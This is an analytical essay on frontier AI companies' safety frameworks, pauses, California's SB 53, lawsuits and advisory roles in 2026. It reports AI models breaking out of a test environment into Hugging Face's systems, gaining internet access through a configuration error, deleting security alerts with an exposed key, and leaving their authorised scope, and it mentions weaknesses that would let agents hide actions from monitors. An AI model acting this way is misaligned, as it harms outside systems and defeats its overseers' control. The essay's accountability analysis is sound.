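In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable unreleased one. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has passed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several specialists thought the models might already have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model met the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how it worked.

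Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models crossed the threshold, but he also gave the best reason for doubt. The first condition covers flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones used in July may not have been serious enough. His point doesn't apply to the second condition, which doesn't mention severity. That condition would depend on whether the attack was new in kind and how well protected the target was, and OpenAI's framework defines neither precisely.

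OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, stated that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as "High", one level below Critical. It did not discuss the rating of the unreleased model that took part in the break-in.

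The same announcement covered Astra, another unreleased model, which was not involved in the break-in. After new tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

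Eleven days later OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. On 28 August it restarted a large training run, which it had been holding back, for future versions of Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra was indeed Critical, the first model it had placed at that level, and declared the safeguards good enough for release. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber features at first, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

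By the time OpenAI made the formal finding, it considered the problem solved. This is partly by design, since under the framework the company is meant to start on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to reach a threshold. But OpenAI has described only partial pauses in its work on Astra, and it continued some of that work between 7 August and 1 September. Whether this broke the rule depends on when Astra became Critical and when OpenAI finished specifying its standards, and OpenAI controls both dates.

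OpenAI did publish some evidence about the safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. But the post doesn't say what refusal rate a Critical standard would require, so readers can't tell whether Astra passed.

The halting rule was weak, and it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI broke it. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before reaching the Critical level, and whether it did is a little easier to judge. In its September announcement, it applied the same two conditions as in the 2025 text and mentioned no new version, so it seems to have reached that level before finishing the update. Since OpenAI had written only that it "expected" to update first, critics can call it unprepared, but they can't fairly say it broke a promise on this point.

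### The pauses of 2026

Despite these disputes, developers have sometimes made sacrifices for safety. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most important work for safety reasons, and OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to release. A company that cared only about appearances would be reluctant to do this. How much credit a company deserves depends partly on whether it was keeping an earlier promise or responding to an accident.

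| What the company held back | What prompted it | Whether an earlier promise required it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of models intended for release, for two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face break-in | Only if the models involved were already Critical |
| OpenAI: Astra work below its new security standard, from 7 August | Its own tests of Astra | Yes, at least in part |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Both of the above | Partly |
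| OpenAI: training and internal use of its leading models, for 11 days to 1 October | A model gained limited internet access | No rule called for this particular pause |
| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Its own safety tests | Probably, under its general rule on releases |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, for several weeks in the summer | Its models had broken into outside systems during tests | No, since it had given up its pause pledge |

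The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and improves based on its scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the general slowdown to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were more than a reaction to the break-in. That claim is fair for the measures specific to Astra, which followed from tests that nobody outside the company would have known about. It is less convincing for the two-week pause, which OpenAI later said came after the incident and served to strengthen its training systems.

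OpenAI says that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that automated monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. If the estimate is right, this is a considerable expense, and it continues after the pause ends. The figure is OpenAI's own, and the company says it varies a lot between kinds of work.

A pause after a public accident is weaker evidence of care than a pause before one, even if both require the same sacrifice. Suppose 90% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones would stop after their models had broken into another company, since both need to repair the damage and calm the authorities. An observer who initially thought a developer was 50% likely to be careful should raise that estimate to only 60% after seeing the pause. Suppose also that 50% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones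 would stop because of a private test result. That pause should raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 83%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to the real pauses.

The second pause shows how little outsiders can observe at the time. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI later attributed the pause instead to a research model that had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The company said it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause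 over security concerns*). That puts the start at about 20 September, so the public heard about the pause when it was nearly half over.

OpenAI had said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Before resuming, it cut its training systems off from the internet and set teams of AI agents to find ways out. The agents found some, and OpenAI says it fixed them. It published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, about three weeks after training had restarted, so outsiders could not examine its reasons for resuming beforehand.

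On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of AI systems, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI they had carried out earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The review is good evidence that these weaknesses were real. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

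The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributed the decision to the model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope. A careless company could have released the model and kept the test results to itself, at least for a time. OpenAI had also promised in its framework not to release highly capable models until it had sufficiently reduced their risks. But a model that ignores its instructions is also a poor product, and customers would soon have complained, so concern for sales would have led to the same decision.

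Anthropic, by contrast, showed that a company can act carefully without having promised to. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced at the end of August that, after finding that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Six months earlier, it had given up its promise to pause unilaterally, so that promise can't have compelled it to act. But the pause covered only some environments and followed an accident, while the old pledge was meant to stop development before one could happen.

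By November OpenAI was presenting its restraint as a settled policy. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of how the company now controls the pace of its work. It also said that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release to the public. This is more useful than a statement of good intentions, because someone could check the dates and results of each review. So far, OpenAI has left that checking to its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board.

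### What an insider can establish

Insiders can sometimes say what a developer's documents leave out. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to Mint, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" with less care than he thought necessary. He traced this to a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

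Robinson wanted AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields, and Business Today gives nuclear power and aviation as his examples. He also wanted new science to ensure that much more capable systems would make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it in place before anyone builds them. OpenAI replied that it was working more with external evaluators and improving its monitoring, and said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

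His testimony deserves more weight than most outside criticism because he helped turn OpenAI's test results into public reports, so he was well placed to see how the work was done, and he gave up a senior job to speak. If he described a particular event, such as a manager cutting a test short to meet a launch date, his word would be direct evidence that it happened. However, the charge reported in Mint and Business Today is a judgement about culture. It shows that a well-informed person found the level of care unacceptable, but not that any safety report was false, that OpenAI broke a particular promise, or that its leaders knew they were taking too much risk.

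It is also hard to know how typical he is. Suppose a careful company has 20 senior safety staff, and each has a 5% chance in any year of leaving with a public warning, perhaps because they disagree with a reasonable decision. If they all decide independently, the chance that at least one will do so in a given year is 64%, so a single such departure would be unremarkable. The chance of five in a year is only about 1 in 400.

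Robinson wrote that he was "joining a parade of former colleagues" from OpenAI and other leading companies, which makes his account harder to dismiss. Still, people who leave often know and may persuade one another, so their warnings are not independent. Some warnings are also too vague to test. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He didn't say exactly why he was leaving.

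Unlike the people who spoke to Kahn about superalignment, Robinson was not anonymous, which counts in his favour. But several of Kahn's sources independently confirmed that the team never got close to its 20%, and OpenAI could have disproved that with a single figure. It has no such simple way to disprove Robinson's charge about its culture. Its reply about pausing doesn't do so, because a company can stop after an accident and still hurry between launches. Dated records would help most, such as those showing how long each safety team had to test a model and whether anyone asked for more time.

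## Safety claims before regulators and courts

A company can ignore a journalist or a former employee who asks for such records, but it is much harder to ignore a state attorney general, who can demand them with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. A court can also fine the company for a false claim or order it to change its conduct. These powers should make a safety claim more informative, because a careless developer has more to fear from making it.

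For most of the promises described so far, the only penalty for a breach was embarrassment. California changed this with SB 53, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The words "comply with" make it illegal for a company to break its own framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of models used only inside the company, but its contents are otherwise largely up to the company. The law sets no risk thresholds of its own and doesn't require outside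 assessment.

The law also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model. The 2023 White House commitments set no such deadline. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after the model's release, so it would have missed the deadline unless a court accepted that an "experimental" release open to the public was mainly for evaluation. The law exempts releases made mainly for that purpose.

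SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars the larger developers from making one about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so a company relying on this defence needs an honest belief and a sensible basis for it. The defence covers only statements, so it does not excuse a company that breaks its framework by an honest mistake.

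A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The claims OpenAI made about ChatGPT for Teens therefore fall outside the ban, even if they are misleading.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the fines are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary posted soon after the governor signed the bill. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An earlier draft allowed $10 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the reduction and the good-faith defence among the late amendments.

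The provisions on evidence may matter more than the fine. A company can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It also can't use a contract to stop employees covered by the law from reporting a violation to the attorney general. OpenAI's old non-disparagement clause could not lawfully prevent such a report now. But this protection doesn't cover reports to journalists, so the state may learn things that the public doesn't.

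### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed clause

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards at this level to stop a model from deceiving the company, sabotaging its safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

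The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring the safeguards whenever a model is rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI says they are needed only when that rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the existing wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression of requiring safeguards "for any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity". It promised to make the condition more explicit in a later version.

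Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that, from reading the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. This complaint is fair, because OpenAI published its interpretation in the same document where it announced the model's rating.

OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this did not prevent harm in the way a full safeguards report for internal use would require. If the Midas Project's interpretation is right, OpenAI's own system card is therefore strong evidence of a breach.

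Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts agreed, but it admitted that it had no robust test for it. The evidence in the system card is mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in one test of long, multi-stage attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks.

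OpenAI also treated its uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It gave the model a High cyber rating because it could not rule out that level of ability. It could not rule out autonomy with a robust test either, but it proceeded as if the model lacked it. Had OpenAI been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber, the safeguards would have been required on either reading.

### How vague wording survives a binding law

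Under SB 53, a court can decide what a company's framework means, which previously only the company could do, but what the state must prove still depends on the company's wording. If a framework promises certain safeguards "before any internal use" of a dangerous model, the state must show that staff used the model without them. If the promise applies only "where appropriate", the state must also show that the safeguards were appropriate, and the company will have experts who disagree. If the framework says only that the company "may" apply the safeguards, showing that they were missing would not prove a violation. SaferAI's researchers found such discretionary wording in most frameworks.

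OpenAI's clause differs because the dispute is over a missing condition. A court could reject OpenAI's reading of the unclear clause, but the ambiguity would still help the company against a charge of making a false statement. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. If its reading was reasonable and honestly held, the good-faith defence should protect that statement even if a court later preferred the other reading.

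Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI broke this promise or had written a weaker one than it appeared to. Drafts and emails from when OpenAI wrote the clause could be subpoenaed, and they might settle the matter by showing whether the company had the condition in mind from the start. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its lawyers would need technical help to judge the proxy tests. Hirst and Hossain, writing for the law firm Jenner & Block, reported that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

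Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, so long as the company follows the current version and is honest about it.

### California's case against OpenAI

The case that Attorney General Rob Bonta did bring against OpenAI centres on a different event, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the term generally means an incident that causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, except in a test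 "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes that exception to include OpenAI's test. This is debatable, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking, not their willingness to deceive it. Even if the exception did not apply, the state would have had to show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, as it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* noted that a subpoena doesn't mean investigators have found a violation. The state sued on 16 November. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public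 nuisance but not SB 53, although a breach of another law can support an unfair-competition claim.

The state alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" for weeks that its agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

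Those are allegations, and "ignored" implies something quite different from "missed". If OpenAI's managers saw the signs and kept describing the tests as secure, they knew the claim was doubtful. If nobody noticed the signs, nobody lied about them, but the claim of constant oversight was still wrong. In an August letter to OpenAI, several states make the more modest charge that the company never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" environment was secure or isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

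Bonta's office calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's February system card gives this some support. In one simulated attack, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key that the testers had accidentally left exposed and used it to delete security alerts. It kept trying similar methods after the testers fixed the fault. The exercise was about evading detection, so the testers were partly looking for this behaviour. But OpenAI knew, five months before the break-in, that its models would exploit mistakes in a test environment.

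OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (his full reply is in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). But according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

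The power to demand documents does not guarantee that the state gets them quickly, but the investigation did produce a number that outsiders didn't have. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents could range from a trivial breach of a rule to an incident like the one involving Hugging Face, and the state says OpenAI has refused to give the details that would show how serious they were.

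Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI test and develop its models safely, pay for its violations and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The wording of any order will matter as much as that of a framework. In October 2025, during OpenAI's restructuring, he announced that he had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). An order that general would lead to more argument about what it meant. If the order instead specified how OpenAI must isolate its test systems, who must monitor them and how soon the company must report an escape, an inspector could check whether OpenAI had complied.

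### Deception law and "AI-washing"

Ordinary consumer law covers claims that SB 53 leaves out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has used much the same test for deception since 1983. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

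This test is close to the definition of safety-washing, with materiality in place of credit. It works less well on general praise than on factual claims, such as a company's statement that it tests models without internet access. When a company calls safety its "top priority", there is little that a court could show to be false.

In September 2026, news organisations reported that the FTC was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In such an investigation, the FTC could obtain the internal test results that outside testers of ChatGPT for Teens lacked, and use them to establish what a company knew when it advertised a protection. Like California's subpoena, the investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

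Some states have gone further and sued OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and negligence, among other things. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. This is less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total could reach $10 million if a court counted each of 1,000 misled users as a violation. In October a bipartisan group of eight states brought further suits over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

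The closest precedent for punishing exaggerated claims about AI comes from financial regulation. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over what it called "AI-washing". Delphia had said its AI used clients' data to make predictions, but the SEC found that it did not. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

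These cases were fairly easy because the claims concerned plain facts about what the firms did. The same approach should work for a developer's claim that it ran a certain test before release. A claim that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is a judgement, so the regulator would have to show that the company didn't believe it or had no reasonable basis for it. The precedent has become more relevant since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, because a listed company must make regular disclosures to investors and answer for errors in them.

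### Audits required by law

Lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong, but an audit could find a broken promise earlier. Illinois's SB 315 makes audits of AI developers mandatory from 2028. California's SB 53 requires a large developer only to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Members of Congress are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters.

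Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that badly defined audits could make matters worse by giving false assurance, which they called "audit-washing". In their view, an audit is informative only if the public knows who carried it out, what they examined, why, and by what standard. A company that picks a friendly auditor and a narrow question can pass the audit, then advertise the result as proof of safety.

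The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how this could happen without dishonesty. An auditor hired to check whether OpenAI had followed its framework would first have had to choose a reading of the disputed clause. OpenAI might well have passed under its own reading and would probably have failed under the Midas Project's. Readers of a one-line certificate would not know that the result depended on this choice. A law can reduce the problem by requiring auditors to publish the standard they applied and where they had to interpret it.

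Auditors' independence is harder to legislate for. A simple rule could bar auditors from owning shares in the developer, but they could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Having a public body choose the auditor would remove much of that incentive, and so would random re-checks of completed audits.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A company that can be punished for its statements has a reason to make fewer of them. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban on misleading statements would lead companies to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, since saying nothing in interviews and blog posts is safer than relying on a good-faith defence. Another replied that companies can't go silent altogether, because the law also requires them to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Both are right, since the law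 guarantees some disclosure but does nothing to encourage companies to speak candidly in interviews.

Companies could also keep publishing frameworks but put less in them. The most direct evidence is the thin Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote to satisfy SB 53. Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge soon afterwards is weaker evidence, because the pledge was in its voluntary policy, not in the document it wrote for the law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to restore its pause commitments and replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers. Such promises are also the easiest for a court to enforce, so a cautious lawyer would advise against them.

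A better test would compare how often developers weakened their frameworks before and after January 2026, and check whether those covered by SB 53 did so more often than those it does not cover. There are so few developers that even this comparison would leave some doubt.

The fines alone are unlikely to deter many companies from making promises. If a company sees a 20% chance that it will break a promise and have to pay the full $1 million, the expected cost is $200,000, which is little for a business with revenue above $500 million. The fine also gives the company little reason to keep a promise that has become expensive.

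Lawsuits are a stronger deterrent, because they can threaten a company's profits and force it to disclose internal documents. They can also discourage companies from being candid. Much of the evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, including the ambiguous clause, the inadequate monitoring and the deleted alerts, comes from a system card that OpenAI wrote in far more detail than SB 53 requires. The law requires only summaries, and companies are "encouraged, but not required" to go further.

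## What advisers to AI developers could see, say and stop

Unlike a court, an adviser cannot order a developer to hand over documents and sees only what the developer chooses to show. But an adviser may hear about a problem months before any court does, and may persuade the company to fix it. How much this should reassure the public depends on who picks and pays the advisers, what they can see, whether they can speak publicly, whether they can stop anything, and what happens when they disagree with the company. Five cases have enough of a public record to answer at least some of these questions.

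### Dan Hendrycks and xAI

When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, the company named Dan Hendrycks as its safety adviser. Hendrycks already ran the Center for AI Safety, which two months earlier had published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by hundreds of academics and industry leaders. According to TIME, the centre's newsletter had warned, after reports of Musk's plans, that a new company would probably increase competition between developers and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company would approach safety, and that exchange led to his recruitment.

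Hendrycks told TIME that the warning still stood. But he expected Musk's resources to make xAI a leading developer, and he preferred to advise it on making its systems safe. By his account, he raised the danger of competition when he first met Musk, and Musk agreed that xAI should not join a race towards extinction.

xAI paid him $1 a year and gave him no equity, an arrangement he said was meant to avoid conflicts of interest. In November 2024 he also began advising Scale AI, which labels data for training models, for $12 a year and again without equity, as Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported. He had learned that summer how much such things matter. He was helping to draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that would have required companies to use auditing tools, while he was an investor in Gray Swan AI, which was developing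 such tools. After critics pointed this out, he said he would give up the investment and continue as an unpaid adviser.

A token salary removes the most obvious reason to go easy on a company, but an adviser may still keep quiet to protect their access. It is hard to tell how much access Hendrycks had to lose. A biography published by the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI, 2025) says he held the role "independently". Neither this biography nor TIME nor Goldman says what xAI showed him, how often he met its staff, or whether he had agreed to keep anything confidential.

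His influence is most likely to show in xAI's safety framework. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI promised to publish one by the next summit, in February 2025. It published a draft that month and said it would release a revised version within three months. In May the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed this deadline, and xAI did not publish the finished framework until August. The framework relied partly on MASK, a test of lying that xAI used to decide which models it could deploy. Researchers at Hendrycks's centre and at Scale AI had created MASK, so xAI was using his colleagues' work, but it could have chosen a published benchmark without his advice.

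If he did shape the framework, the result was modest. The framework scored below the median in SaferAI's ranking, and xAI soon released a coding model that exceeded the MASK limit. The company said the limit did not apply to that model.

### Grok 4's missing report

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI had not published safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either, and that it did not respond to questions about whether a card for Grok 4 existed. When critics claimed that the company had done no safety testing at all, Hendrycks denied it in a post on X. He wrote that xAI had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model, but he gave no results.

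Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results showed a need for more safeguards. Marks worked for a competitor, but his questions were reasonable, and Hendrycks's post didn't answer them.

As the company's safety adviser, Hendrycks was well placed to know whether the tests had taken place, so his post is fairly good evidence that they had, but hardly any evidence that Grok 4 was safe. He would have objected to a bad result only if he had seen the results and felt free to object. Someone who knew his reputation might assume that he would have objected, and any extra trust based on that assumption was unearned, even if everything he wrote was accurate.

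xAI did publish a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, about six weeks after the release. It included scores on tests of knowledge relevant to hacking and to biological and chemical weapons. This supports Hendrycks's account, although results published in August don't establish what xAI knew when it released the model in July.

The delay is easy to criticise but harder to call a broken promise. xAI never joined the 2023 White House commitments. In Seoul it promised to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments, but the text set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. That promise was weak enough that publishing six weeks late was arguably consistent with it. SB 53 would now forbid such a delay by a large developer.

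### What Hendrycks may have changed at xAI

Former xAI employees have described a company where safety advice had little effect. Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present his findings, because he kept complaining about safety. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, the suit accuses his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, of ignoring Musk's instructions to set up safety processes. Ba allegedly said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented figures to avoid an audit required by European law, until Musk intervened. Neither xAI nor SpaceX, which now owns it, had commented when the article appeared.

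Kim has a stake in his lawsuit, and he may not be independent of Hendrycks. Financial Express reports that Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety. That is probably a mistake, since Hendrycks is the centre's executive director, but Kim may well work there.

Other former employees blamed Musk. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that one of them told The Verge that "there is zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. The source was anonymous, and the "zero safety" claim can't be literally true, since xAI ran at least some tests. The source's account also conflicts with Kim's picture of Musk. Hendrycks needed to persuade Musk if the anonymous source is right, but if Kim is right, persuading him might have changed little, because Ba, who led AI safety at xAI, wasn't carrying out Musk's instructions.

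The best sign that Hendrycks had some influence on Musk is that Musk publicly backed SB 1047 in August 2024. Hendrycks had helped to draft the bill, and OpenAI opposed it. But Musk had been calling for AI regulation for about a decade, so he might have supported the bill anyway.

xAI's fall to an F in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index is also hard to interpret. A failing grade after three years suggests that Hendrycks did not turn xAI into a careful company. It doesn't establish that he made no difference, because without him xAI might have published a weaker framework, or published it later. He may have talked the company out of something dangerous that nobody outside has heard about. He may equally have been ignored from the start. Only xAI's records or the people involved could settle this.

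Hendrycks appears to have stopped advising xAI on 18 November 2026. He was still its safety adviser in February, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI's Founding Team* (2026), although Ba had just left. Babuschkin, his original contact, had left the previous August to start an AI safety fund, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). At a New York Times conference on 18 November, the moderator introduced Hendrycks as someone who had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026) reports the remark without naming the companies, but xAI was the best known of them.

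He called on stage for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but AI companies had blocked them for years, "so now it's, we're going to need a more blunt intervention". This complaint is about lobbying and doesn't show whether he thought his time at xAI had been wasted. If he gave up his advisory roles to campaign without a conflict of interest, that suggests he saw some tension between advising developers and opposing them in public.

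The same day, his centre published its statement against Anthropic. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists signatories who rarely agree about AI, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The centre's head had advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, apparently until that day. He held no shares in xAI, which weakens any suggestion of a financial motive. But he had publicly defended xAI over a missing safety report, and readers may reasonably ask why his centre singled out Anthropic.

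Hendrycks's own writing gives people grounds to ask about his role as an adviser to xAI. He co-wrote two of the main texts on safety-washing, the 2023 survey of catastrophic risks and *Safetywashing*, and the second came out while he was advising the company. *Safetywashing* criticises the habit of counting anything a famous safety researcher does as safety work. People with that habit might also give a company credit just for having such a researcher as its adviser.

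### OpenAI's council and the plan for erotic chats

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. It chose the eight members, whose backgrounds include psychology and cognitive neuroscience, and said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. Hours later, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would begin to allow erotica for verified adults in December. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he had not warned his staff, and the timing added to their frustration. The council was only hours old, so it could hardly have advised on the plan as a body before the public heard about it.

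Its members expressed strong reservations afterwards. In January 2026 OpenAI's representatives met them and said the company was going ahead anyway. The members were furious and unanimous in their objections, according to *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times. They warned that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to access the chats. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

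The Decoder writes that the council "voted unanimously", but the Journal mentions no vote, and the meeting it describes sounds more like a briefing that went badly. A formal vote would suggest that the council had a procedure for recording its objections, and OpenAI would then have had to disregard them openly.

Data supported the members' fear about children. OpenAI was building a system to predict users' ages, and at one point it misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults. Even if only a small fraction of them had looked for erotica, that would be a lot of children. The Journal attributes the error rate to people familiar with the matter, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI had shared it with the council.

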